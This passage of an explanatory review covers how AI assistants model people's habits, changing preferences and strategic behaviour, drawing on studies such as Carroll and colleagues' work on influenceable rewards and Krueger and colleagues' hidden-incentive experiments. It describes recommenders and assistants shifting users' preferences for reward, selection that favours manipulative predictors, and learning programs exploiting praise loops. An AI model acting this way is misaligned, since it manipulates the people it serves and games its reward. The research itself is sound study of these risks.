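A single network covered all participants, so its advantage may come partly from using each person's early choices to infer their style. Eckstein and colleagues ran further analyses and concluded that this does not account for their main results, though they accept that it may contribute. The value learner's 60.6% accuracy is still far above chance, so it can usefully forecast people's choices in this task even if it describes their learning badly.

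Three of the same researchers also worked on *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model searched for better equations by repeatedly rewriting short programs that predict choices. The search first kept the programs that fitted best, then looked for simpler ones that fitted nearly as well. The human data again came from a task with four keys and payments of 1 to 100 points, so this is not an independent check on the earlier result.

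The programs appeared to update values gradually, but Kasenberg and colleagues found that a simpler rule could replace this step. The latest reward overwrites the old value of the chosen option, while the values of the other options drift towards the recent average. Under this rule, a high reward last time should make someone stay, while high rewards before that should make them switch, because they raised the value of the alternatives and no longer count towards the value of the current option. The researchers found this pattern in the human data.

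Their results on repetition are harder to reconcile with Collins. In two of the programs, the tendency to repeat an option could drop to zero as soon as the person chose something else. When people departed once from an option after a run of choosing it, they were less likely to return to it the longer the run had been, except when runs were very short. If habit built up slowly, longer runs should have made them more likely to return. The tasks may explain the difference. Each of Collins's pictures had a fixed answer, so repetition was usually right, while people facing drifting payments have good reason to leave an option permanently when it declines. Giving an assistant one habit strength for both settings would be unwise.

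### Evidence that people do store values

Some of the best evidence for a slow value learner comes from testing what people remember later. One version of the picture task ends with a test in which participants see two pictures from earlier blocks and choose the one that earned more, without feedback. Too much has happened by then for working memory to help. Bera, Fengler and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning*, fitted models to the learning phase and used them to predict the results of this test.

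Bera and colleagues used data from 255 people, including 87 healthy controls. They fitted one model to choices alone and another to choices and response times, since a slow learner should become gradually faster as well as more accurate. In the control group, the joint model gave a learning rate of only about 0.007 per trial. Its test predictions were slightly underconfident, with a calibration slope of 1.12 where 1 is ideal. The choice-only model overestimated the learning rate and was overconfident, with a slope of 0.66. When the researchers set the learning rate to zero, the simulated participants no longer matched people's accuracy and responded too slowly.

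This shows that working memory is not enough. It is weaker evidence against a repetition habit, because both models compared contained a value learner, and removing it left no slow process in its place. Still, a record of how often someone pressed a key for the cow seems poorly suited to judging how often the cow led to a reward. Collins accepts that results from delayed tests agree with standard accounts of RL. A model with all three processes (memory, habit and value learning) also reproduced the pattern of errors in Collins's data. It fitted worse than the two-process model after a penalty for its extra complexity, but Collins does not rule it out, and other experimental designs might reveal a larger role for value learning.

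Other studies using the picture task also include a value learner in their models. *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* links dopamine in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, to both processes. *Dual process impairments in reinforcement learning and working memory systems*, a study of anxiety, found that models in which the two processes learn independently could not reproduce people's answers in the test phase.

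Other evidence comes from a two-step task, which Morris and Cushman presented as a game about spaceships. The player first chooses left or right. Left leads to a green screen 80% of the time and a yellow one otherwise, and right does the reverse. On the coloured screen, the player chooses again and gains or loses up to five points. Suppose a player goes left, lands on yellow by chance and gains points. A planner will go right next time, because right usually leads to yellow, whereas a model-free learner will go left again, because going left was followed by a gain.

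The 96 participants showed both effects. The planner's pattern was stronger, but a win also made people repeat their first choice whichever screen they had landed on. Earlier critics had explained the second effect by suggesting that players choose a sequence such as "left, then left" as one unit. A player who learns only that the sequence won will repeat it without having stored a value for each step. Morris and Cushman used graded payoffs and showed players which path had led to them, which should rule out this explanation. But they also found separate signs that people use such sequences. After a win, players who repeated their first choice also tended to repeat the second, and more quickly, even when they had landed on a different colour. A person who carries out a sequence as one unit has made one decision, so an assistant that counts each step as a separate choice will overestimate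 how much it has learned.

Researchers still dispute how much the two-step task shows about model-free learning. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) found that people given more detailed instructions mostly planned and showed little or no simple model-free influence. In an article about that work, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they explain that a person who plans with a mistaken idea of the game can look partly model-free. Morris and Cushman had explained the transitions and given players 25 practice rounds, so confusion is a less likely explanation of their results, though still a possible one. A model-free strategy can also look like planning under some conditions, as Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) showed with simulations in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*.

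Bera and colleagues disagree with Collins about whether the slow process stores values, but their value learner also gave failures much less weight than successes. In both accounts, when working memory is full, a few failures do little to stop someone from repeating what they usually do, which matters more to an assistant than whether the slow process stores values.

### From key presses to daily life

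*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* describes the standard laboratory test for habit. An animal or person first learns to do something for a reward, such as food. In a separate session, the experimenter makes the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with a toxin. The experimenter then tests whether the trained action continues when no food arrives. If it does, the food's current value can't be driving it. Many such studies found that actions had not become habitual even after extensive training.

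Habits have been especially hard to produce in people. According to *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, one well-known study succeeded with extensive training, but several attempts to replicate it failed. In the paper's own experiment, which used a game on participants' phones, longer training made people less sensitive to the reward losing its value. Surprisingly, the most engaged players, who got more practice and more rewards, were more likely to stay sensitive to that loss. In an exploratory analysis, people who relied more on model-free learning also tended to stay sensitive, the opposite of what we would expect if model-free learning were the same as habit.

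*Habits Need Time* argues that when short training seems to produce habits, the test is probably at fault. This is a reason for caution about Collins's slow process, which appears within a block that shows each picture at most 15 times. The process resembles a habit in that it repeats earlier actions whatever their outcome, but nobody has shown that it is an early stage of the kind of habit that makes someone drive to their old office. Key-press tasks also hurry people, whereas someone in their own kitchen can stop and think. But people repeat everyday actions thousands of times, so habits at home could be much stronger than any formed during an hour in the laboratory.

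Records of daily life cover longer periods than experiments can. *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?* (2023) analyses data from a gym chain and from a company that monitors handwashing in hospitals. The Chen Institute's *No Magic Number for Time It Takes to Form Habits* reports that the data cover four years of visits by over 30,000 gym users, and handwashing by over 3,000 hospital staff across almost 100 shifts. Caltech's article of the same name reports that 69% of gymgoers were more likely to go on the same days of the week. This may be habit, but people with a fixed work schedule would show the same pattern if they chose sensibly every week. Because nobody controls the rewards in these settings, the records don't settle whether people are acting from habit or choosing sensibly, which the laboratory tasks try to determine.

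The handwashing data come from hospital workers who had to start wearing badges that recorded when they washed their hands. The researchers treated this change as a shock, after which workers might have to rebuild a habit they already had. An assistant that watches and helps may disrupt a household's routines in the same way, so habits recorded before it was installed could be a poor guide to behaviour afterwards.

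### When the tea moves

An assistant can mistake a habit for a preference. Suppose someone has always kept tea and biscuits in cupboard A, and then a housemate moves the tea to cupboard B. Each morning the assistant sees which cupboard the person tries first, but not what they take out. It knows that they want the same thing every day, and it considers tea and biscuits equally likely.

If the person wants tea, the reward has moved from A to B. A value learner with a learning rate of 0.3 lowers its value for A from 1 to 0.7 after the first morning's failure and to 0.49 after the second. A habit for A keeps growing after each failure. Suppose its strength starts at 0.6 and rises at a rate of 0.1. For simplicity, assume that B stays at a value of 0.5 for the value learner and a strength of 0.1 for the habit, and that both choose by the Boltzmann formula with β = 5.

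| Failures at A so far | Value of A | Value learner tries A | Habit strength of A | Creature of habit tries A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 92% | 0.60 | 92% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 73% | 0.64 | 94% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 49% | 0.68 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 31% | 0.71 | 95% |
| 4 | 0.24 | 21% | 0.74 | 96% |

The value learner and the habitual chooser behave the same way on the first morning. By the fifth, the value learner mostly chooses B, while the habitual chooser is more likely to choose A than on any earlier morning.

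Suppose the assistant sees the person open A first on all five mornings. If it models the person as a value learner, it calculates that a tea drinker would do this only 2% of the time. Someone who wants biscuits is still rewarded for opening A, so A's value stays at 1 and the probability of five visits is 0.92^5, or about 67%. The assistant therefore assigns a 97% probability to the person wanting biscuits.

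If the person acts from habit, the same five visits are almost no evidence of whether they are a tea drinker or a biscuit eater. A tea drinker would make all five visits with a probability of 75%. A biscuit eater succeeds on every visit, which strengthens the habit. If the habit grows at a rate of 0.3, the probability of five visits is 83%. The AI's belief that the person is a biscuit eater should therefore have risen only from 50% to 52%.

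Most people would remember after a morning or two that the tea was gone. Suppose the person chooses from memory half the time and, when they do, never returns to A after a failure. A tea drinker would then open A five times in a row only about 5% of the time, and the visits would justify 95% confidence that the person wants biscuits, close to what the value-learning assistant believed. The size of the mistake therefore depends on whether the person is paying attention, and a value-learning model has no variable for attention. The assistant would correct its belief if it saw the person leave cupboard A empty-handed, but it has little reason to look when it is already 97% sure.

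## Preferences and skills that change during the interaction

Over weeks of help, people get better at the task and at predicting what the assistant will do. Their preferences may also drift for reasons unconnected with the assistant, as when a coffee drinker goes off coffee, and sometimes the assistant's own actions change what they want. A model of the person fitted on the first day misses these changes. If the person's skills have improved or their tastes have drifted on their own, the assistant can refit its model. But refitting isn't enough when the assistant caused the change in preferences, because someone also has to decide whether to judge the help by what the person wanted before or what they want now.

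### Teaching someone to steer a robot arm

People who steer a robot arm for the first time have a wrong picture of how it moves. They may underestimate its inertia, for example. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, treat this picture as a set of numbers, θ_H, that changes with experience. Their human model has two parts. The first is the Boltzmann formula, with values computed as if the person's picture were correct, so a clumsy command counts as a sensible command for a different arm. The second is a rule for how the picture changes:

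$$\theta_H^{t+1} = f_L\big(\theta_H^0,\; x^{0:t+1},\; u_H^{0:t}\big).$$

Here x stands for the states the person has seen and u_H for their commands, so the next θ_H depends on the initial θ_H and on all the states and commands since. Tian and colleagues trained a neural network to serve as f_L, using recordings of people getting used to a robot arm, rather than assuming a particular theory of learning. Because θ_H can't be observed, they searched for the initial θ_H and the update rule that made the recorded commands most probable.

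The assistant then plans with θ_H as part of the state. The arm carries out the average of the person's command and the assistant's, so the assistant can influence what the person sees and therefore what they learn. The assistant loses reward for any gap between the person's picture and the true one, and for changing the person's commands.

Twelve people provided the recordings, and ten others took part in the test. They steered the arm around four targets in a diamond pattern by pointing a finger at a webcam. The software made the arm drift steadily in one direction. Each person faced one drift direction with the teaching assistant and another without it, for three runs of about a minute each. With teaching, people's commands were significantly closer to the best possible ones (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). Nobody had programmed a teaching method, but the assistant began by exaggerating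 the drift, which seems to have helped people correct for it sooner.

Despite the benefit, participants reported no significant improvement in their control of the arm (p = 0.689) or their understanding of it (p = 0.299), perhaps because the sessions were so short. The commands are also only an indirect sign of what people had learned, and they come from the teaching sessions, so the study doesn't show how well people would steer later on their own. Tian and colleagues also warn that if someone has a bias that the Boltzmann formula leaves out, such as short-sightedness, the network will adjust θ_H to compensate. The assistant may then try to correct a misunderstanding that the person doesn't have.

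### Keeping up with a table-tennis player

People also behave differently once an assistant is there, so recordings made before it arrived can mislead from the start. Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues (2022), in *i-Sim2Real*, faced this problem with a robot built to keep table tennis rallies going with a person. To train it in simulation, they needed to know how people hit the ball to it, but people can rally only with a robot that can already play.

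The researchers began with a crude model of a human player. They recorded a player hitting balls across the table with no robot playing, and used 16 numbers to describe the range of starting positions, velocities and landing points. The simulated player drew each shot at random from these ranges. After training in simulation, the robot practised with the real player. The researchers added that player's new shots to the data, refitted the ranges and trained the robot again, for three rounds in all.

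Five players each trained one robot this way and, for comparison, another that went through simulation only once but had the same total practice with the player. Players did not know which robot they faced. Rallies with the refitted robot were about 70% longer for the two beginners and about 175% longer for the two intermediate players. The one advanced player did much better with the single-round robot. This may be because the refitted robot had started to return the ball fast and with topspin, the player hit it back even faster, and the human model did not include spin, but Abeyruwan and colleagues could not fully explain the result.

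A further test separated the effect of the human model from that of the extra rounds of training. A robot that started with the nearly final human model did about as well with beginners and intermediate players after 35% of the practice. Most of the gain therefore came from the better human model. The ranges changed a lot after the first round and less after the second, but this pattern can't be attributed to growing skill alone, because the task had also changed from hitting balls across the table to rallying.

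Two other players then tried each robot. The refitted robots kept about 70% of their performance with these new partners, compared with 30% for the single-round ones. Each refit pooled the new shots with all the old ones, so the ranges mostly widened, and Abeyruwan and colleagues suspect that this variety helped the robots play with strangers. Varied partners had a similar benefit in Overcooked. Pooling the shots also means that the model was not exactly tracking a changing person, since it kept the shots they used to play. There were only five players, and four of them co-wrote the paper.

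### When preferences drift

Old evidence does more harm when a preference has changed. Suppose people choose between coffee and tea each morning and make the one they prefer 73% of the time. An assistant that assumes preferences never change starts with even odds on which drink a person prefers, then sees them make coffee 30 mornings in a row. Each cup shifts the odds towards that drink by a factor of about 2.7. If the person then switches to tea and makes it every morning, the assistant needs 31 mornings to conclude that they more likely prefer tea.

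If the assistant's model of the person allows a 1% chance each day that the preference has flipped, four cups of tea are enough. This keeps the assistant's confidence in coffee below about 99.5%, however many cups of coffee it has seen. Assuming a higher chance would shorten the delay further, but the assistant would then mistake more slips for changes of taste. The person might also be discovering a preference they had all along, as Chan and colleagues' bandit players did.

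*HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether language models track such changes over many conversations. It simulates a user whose preferences change after life events, then asks the model to pick the best of five answers. One of the wrong answers fits the preference the user has given up. A model that erred at random would choose that answer in 25% of its errors, so a higher share suggests that it is relying on the old preference. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes inferring the current reward function from a few recent choices, without retraining. It also uses the time people take to decide, which indicates how strongly they prefer one option, and reports better results on simulated and real choices when preferences shift. Both papers treat the change as something that happens to the user and that the assistant only has to notice.

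### Which preferences count

An assistant that plans with a model of how people change may earn more reward by changing them than by working around them. Tian and colleagues simulated a person who wants to put an object in one of three trays but hasn't noticed that only one has room. Their assistant earned reward for reaching the right tray and for intervening as little as possible. A version that assumed the person's goal was fixed worked against them for a while, then stopped resisting and carried out their commands. A version that planned with a model of how the person learns intervened more at first, until the person wanted the right tray, and it completed the task and earned more reward. Its reward did not depend on the person's goal. Changing that goal looks helpful here because the researchers assumed that the assistant knew which tray was right.

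To study cases where nobody can assume that, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process. In an assistance game, θ is unknown but fixed. In their dynamic-reward version, it can change along with the state:

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

θ now covers anything that affects how the person judges an outcome, including beliefs and moods, because reward inference can't cleanly separate these from preferences. Each θ has a reward function R_θ that can score any step, even one at which the person held a different θ. We can therefore ask what someone's earlier self thinks of their later life. A problem is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every θ the person could come to hold.

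In their main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his usual self. Bob at first gives 10 points to each step without such content and −100 to each step with it. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives −100 and +100. Over five steps, the totals are:

| Assistant's policy | By Bob's original preferences | By a conspiracy theorist's preferences | By those he holds at each step |
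|---|---|---|---|
| Never show them | +50 | −500 | +50 |
| Always show them | −500 | +500 | +300 |

So leaving Bob alone is helpful by his original preferences but harmful by the ones he could acquire. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, the person holds both sets of preferences, one after the other. Derek longs to be a poet, and his assistant can encourage him, but once he becomes one, he hates it. The encouragement is what he wants at the start, but it leaves him miserable.

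Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for choosing which preferences should count. The last two columns give the policy each standard favours for Bob, who initially dislikes conspiracy theories, and for Derek.

| Standard | Preferences that score each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person holds at that step | Show | Leave alone |
| Final | Those they end up with | Show | Encourage, but stop at the last step |
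| Initial | Those they started with | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Natural shifts | Those they would have had without the assistant | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Constrained real-time | Those they hold at that step, with any influence forbidden | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Myopic | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Privileged | One set chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
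| ParetoUD | All sets, none of which may score the policy below inaction | Leave alone | Leave alone |

The initial standard has two problems, although it seems the safest because it gives no credit for pleasing a changed person. What someone wants at the start may include things that will change them, as with Derek. The standard can also keep people from changing. If the assistant first meets Bob when he is already a conspiracy theorist, then under this standard it should keep him one, even if he later has doubts.

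ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, allows influence only if every version of the person would accept it:

$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi) \ge \mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta,$$

where EU_θ is the expected total reward according to θ and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other passing policy beats for one version without costing another. In Bob's case only inaction passes, because each conspiracy theory costs his original self 110 points compared with doing nothing.

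That caution can also prevent an AI from helping. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI trainer that can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want nudges, but once she has energy, she is glad of them and would want them even when tired. Her example has the same numbers as Bob's, so an AI that follows ParetoUD or the constrained standard never nudges her. No rule that depends only on the mathematical structure can allow the AI to influence Diana but not Bob. To treat them differently, a designer has to judge which influence is legitimate.

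The real-time standard assumes that we can add scores from two versions of Bob, the original and the conspiracy theorist. Without that assumption, a total of 300 points isn't necessarily better than 50, even if each score is accurate. If the original Bob knew about the sum, he could exaggerate his dislike until the total favoured leaving him alone, and the conspiracy theorist could exaggerate in reply. Including θ in the state doesn't help, because the designer still has to choose which θ to use to score each step.

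*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting the amount of influence instead. If d_t measures how far the system shifts a person's preferences at step t, the rule is

$$\sum_t d_t \le B \quad\text{and}\quad d_t \le \delta_{\max},$$

so B limits the total shift and δ_max its speed. This reduces the damage from bad influence without anyone having to identify it in advance, but it restricts Diana's trainer as much as Bob's conspiracy theories. Someone also has to choose the baseline for measuring the shift, and the right one may depend on a person's culture and stage of development.

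### Recommenders that change their users

Recommender systems choose what millions of people see, and their developers often score them by engagement, such as clicks, at the moment it happens. Carroll and colleagues point out that this amounts to the real-time standard. Planning less far ahead removes some of the incentive to influence people, since showing Bob conspiracy theories brings a benefit only from the third step. But clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses users' trust later, so a system that plans only a short way ahead has an incentive to show it. YouTube successfully tested longer planning partly for this reason. However, longer planning can make slower kinds of influence worthwhile, such as encouraging addiction.

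Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose tastes move towards whatever they expect to see. Users with certain tastes also choose more reliably (a higher β), which makes them more profitable to serve. The researchers scored each recommender by the users' current tastes, by their initial tastes, and by the "natural" tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

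| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, trained by RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with credit for all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender looks best if we judge it only by the preferences users have after it has influenced them. It shifted users towards one region of taste, and the short-sighted system did the same to a lesser degree. Training for all three scores together reduced engagement somewhat but kept users much closer to both baselines.

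These calculations used the true rules by which the simulated users changed. A real company would have to learn those rules from records of past behaviour. When Carroll and colleagues did that, the learned human model ranked the recommenders in the same order but overrated the long-term one, scoring it 1.28 by users' initial tastes instead of −0.08. They designed the simulation so that recommenders would benefit from influencing users, so it shows how the problem can arise but not how common it is. In 2022, they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

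### What refitting leaves in place

Refitting the human model more often keeps θ up to date, but the assistant can still gain by changing θ, and a more accurate model can lead to worse behaviour. For example, Bob's assistant might have a perfect model of his preferences and how they change, and score each step by the preferences he will hold at that step. Showing him conspiracy theories for three steps then scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 points, compared with 30 for doing nothing, so the assistant shows them. An assistant that wrongly assumed his original preferences would last would expect −300 from showing them, so it would do nothing.

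A developer could refit the model often and have the assistant plan as though the person's current preferences were permanent. The assistant then has no direct reason to change those preferences, but this doesn't undo a change that has already happened. Suppose someone's own taste is 45% for celebrity news and 55% for science, and a recommender shows only the topic they seem to prefer. After a month, their measured taste is halfway between their own taste and what they were shown. If an early error leads the recommender to show celebrity news, their measured taste for it rises to 72.5%, so the recommender keeps showing it after every refit. If it had started with science, their measured taste for science would have risen to 77.5%, and it would have kept showing science.

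*Performative Prediction* (2020) calls such a result a stable point, meaning that the model is the best fit for the population it has produced and so needs no further retraining. It gives conditions under which repeated retraining reaches one. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of later work, describes retraining as a natural way for a model and its population to reach equilibrium. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves convergence in some cases even when the model's influence is strong, if the population keeps a small signal the model can't alter and the training is suitably adjusted. Convergence means only that the model and the people have stopped changing each other. As the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues notes, people who have been locked in may express a preference to stay as they are during the next round of training.

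Repeated training can also bring back an incentive that planning leaves out. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, gave a program two numbers to predict. A deliberately bad guess about one made the other easier to predict at the next step, but ordinary training didn't lead the program to exploit this. The researchers then trained several copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. This outer loop compared results over longer periods and often selected copies that made the bad guess. In a simulated news recommender, the same method made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. A company that keeps whichever version of its assistant has performed best over several months is running a similar loop.

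Krueger and colleagues tried moving the copies between separate groups of users, so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the small prediction problem but not in the recommender.

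## People who act strategically toward the assistant

People also change their behaviour on purpose because they know that an assistant is watching and will act on what it sees, whereas a recommender can slowly shift someone's taste without the person deciding anything. For example, someone might open the tea cupboard early and leave the door wide open so that the assistant notices. The action is partly a step towards making tea and partly a message. A human model fitted to people alone in their kitchens leaves out the message, so an assistant using that model interprets the early opening as a slip or as evidence of some other goal.

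People who act strategically toward the assistant broadly either teach it or game it. Those who teach choose actions that will show the assistant accurately what they want. Gaming means choosing whatever actions they expect to bring the result they want, even if those actions mislead the assistant about their preferences. Teaching can make an action more informative than the assistant assumes, while gaming can make it mean the opposite of what the assistant infers.

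### Literal and pedagogic people

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call a person literal if they simply pursue their goal, with Boltzmann noise. A pedagogic person chooses actions that will teach their goal to an assistant that assumes they are literal. An assistant is literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person it assumes it is helping.

In their illustration, an assistant watches someone's route to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed, as walking on the pavement always is. If the grass is allowed, a literal person uses either equally often, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose nobody walks on forbidden grass, the assistant starts with even odds, and the person keeps to the pavement. An assistant that assumes the person is literal lowers its probability that the grass is allowed to 1/3. One that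 assumes the person is pedagogic lowers it to zero, because a pedagogic person would have taken the grass if it were allowed.

Now suppose the assistant can take a shortcut across the grass, which earns 3 points if grass is allowed and loses 1 if it isn't. At a probability of 1/3 the shortcut is worth 1/3 of a point on average, so the literal assistant takes it. The pedagogic assistant takes it only if it has seen the person on the grass. The average scores are:

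| | Pedagogic person | Literal person |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic assistant | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Literal assistant | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both assistants lose something when they have the wrong model, but the pedagogic assistant with a literal person does worst. Milli and Dragan prove that this mismatch is never the better of the two in any game where person and assistant share the payoff. If U(H, A) is the average payoff of person H with assistant A, and L and P stand for literal and pedagogic, then

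$$U(H_P, A_P) \ge U(H_P, A_L) \ge U(H_L, A_L) \ge U(H_L, A_P).$$

The first inequality holds because A_P is the best response to H_P, and the last because A_L is the best response to H_L. The middle one assumes that a person who tries to teach a literal assistant does at least as well as one who doesn't try. Their teaching can be imperfect, but the proof fails if it makes things worse. Under the theorem, a pedagogic assistant is still at least as good as a literal one with people who teach exactly as it expects.

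Milli and Dragan then tested both assistants on demonstrations from 60 people in an earlier experiment. Each person crossed a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three tile colours could be safe or deduct 2 points, so the assistant had to choose among eight possible reward functions. Some people earned points only for their own route. Others also earned the points scored by a learner who would see their route and then cross a different grid. These teachers tended to visit several safe colours and walk in loops over safe tiles.

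The pedagogic assistant did significantly worse with the literal people than the literal assistant did with the teachers, as the theorem predicts. More surprisingly, the pedagogic assistant also did slightly worse than the literal assistant when both worked with the teachers, although this difference was not significant. The pedagogic assistant used a leading model of people from cognitive science, with settings chosen to match these demonstrations.

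One reason is that not everyone with an incentive to teach does so. The pedagogic model fitted better than the literal model for only 70% of the teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogic assistant's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal assistant's barely changed. At 90%, the pedagogic assistant would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so the real teachers must have departed from the pedagogic model in other ways too.

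A model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted the teachers' actions much better, but an assistant that used it guessed no better. The teachers were teaching another person, and people may teach a machine differently.

### Praise as a message

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues studied how people teach learning programs, which appeared on screen as dogs. The dog had to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. After each step, the teacher gave feedback, ranging from a mild shock to a few treats.

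Praising every good step creates a loophole if the dog tries to collect as much reward as possible. Suppose each forward step on the path earns 0.5, entering the house earns 1, and stepping back earns nothing. The direct route takes four steps and earns 2.5. With ten steps available, the dog can earn 4 by going forward and back three times before walking to the house. Someone who thinks of rewards as incentives would close this loophole, but someone who uses them to mean "that was right" has no reason to.

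In the first experiment, 36 of 39 people gave feedback that contained at least one loop of this kind. In later experiments, a dog improved regardless of the feedback it received. People gradually praised its intermediate steps less, but still praised them after seven game days of perfect performance.

Ho and colleagues then had 180 people each train one of six programs. Four maximised reward, and two treated feedback as evidence about which action the teacher wanted. People could teach those two the whole task. The reward maximisers learned to stay on the path but often kept collecting praise there instead of entering the house. Simulations had shown that a different pattern of feedback would teach all six programs. But people gave reward maximisers no less praise for intermediate steps, even while the programs were exploiting it.

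An assistant that treats a user's praise as a quantity to maximise has the wrong model of people. Even if it treats praise as a message, it still has to work out what the message means. In one experiment, a group of 15 people mostly rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 tended to praise any step onto the path, even a backward one, apparently to show which places were allowed. People seem to interpret punishment as communication too. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment that gets the message across to work as well as a harmful one.

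### Training an AI at a cost

People will also give up money when they think an AI is learning from them. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In their first experiment, 213 people responded to offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. About half believed that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. This group rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the others did (p = 0.01), although a rejection could cost them part of their bonus, and responded no differently to fairer offers. The same shift appeared in a second experiment when only other people would face the AI.

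People who seem to be teaching an AI may not have planned to. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people who had trained an AI behaved the same way in a later session, even though they knew that no AI was still learning from them. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) changed the game so that the AI would learn to respond to proposals. Participants could then have earned more immediately by accepting low offers, which would also have taught the AI to accept them later, but they still rejected unfair offers. Kool suggests in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfairness. An assistant would misread these people if it assumed either that they were planning ahead or that they were behaving as usual.

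### Steering a recommender

Users of recommender systems have a clearer reason to plan, since what they click today affects what they see tomorrow. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, describe a naive user as someone who responds to each item in whatever way they enjoy most at the time. A strategic user instead follows the policy

$$\pi^{\text{strat}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\mathcal{A}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(Z_t, B_t)\right],$$

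where Z_t is the item shown at step t, B_t is the user's response, U is their enjoyment and 𝒜 is the algorithm they believe is choosing the items. Suppose a cat video is worth 1 to someone, but they expect that watching it will replace ten later videos worth 1 each with cat videos worth 0.8. Watching gains 1 now and loses 2 later, so they skip it. A recommender that assumes a naive user records a dislike.

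Cen and colleagues built a music player to test whether people act strategically toward a recommendation algorithm. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657. Everyone listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others believed the researchers were studying the general public's taste. Before the second session, some people read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, some read that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest were told neither. The player chose every song at random, so any differences between groups came from what people believed.

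People who had read about likes and dislikes used those buttons 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 for those who had read about listening time. People who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes on average than those who didn't. They also skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each song, as if they were getting through the music quickly to give more feedback.

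Mentioning likes may have worked partly as a hint about what the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that people who had read about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less than the uninformed group, although their instructions mentioned neither button. It is also hard for a hint to explain the effect of expecting recommendations. However, people who expected recommendations did not respond more strongly to the information about what the algorithm tracked, although a careful planner would have. They seem to have relied on a general belief that more feedback gives better recommendations.

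In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described clearly strategic behaviour on their own platforms. This figure is rough, because ChatGPT classified the answers and its totals varied widely between runs. One participant gave a "like" to a Blink-182 song they hated, to get more punk recommendations. Others withheld likes from songs they enjoyed, to avoid hearing too many similar ones, or browsed privately to keep a search out of their profile.

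The Blink-182 fan's behavior is hard to classify as teaching or gaming, since the like misreports their opinion of the song but accurately conveys their taste. The recommender's objective may even match what the person wants. The false signal is useful only because the person expects the recommender to interpret likes crudely. A recommender with a better model of people would give them less reason to game it, provided that they knew about the improvement. Until then, a company that tests a new recommender and sees more likes can't be sure that people prefer it, because they may like the songs less and be trying harder to change what it recommends.

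People have a stronger reason to game a system when its goals differ from theirs, as in hiring. In twelve studies with 13,342 participants, people consistently presented themselves differently when they believed an AI would assess them (University of St. Gallen, *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*). They emphasised analytical traits and played down empathy, creativity and intuition, according to Harvard Business Review's *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (2025).

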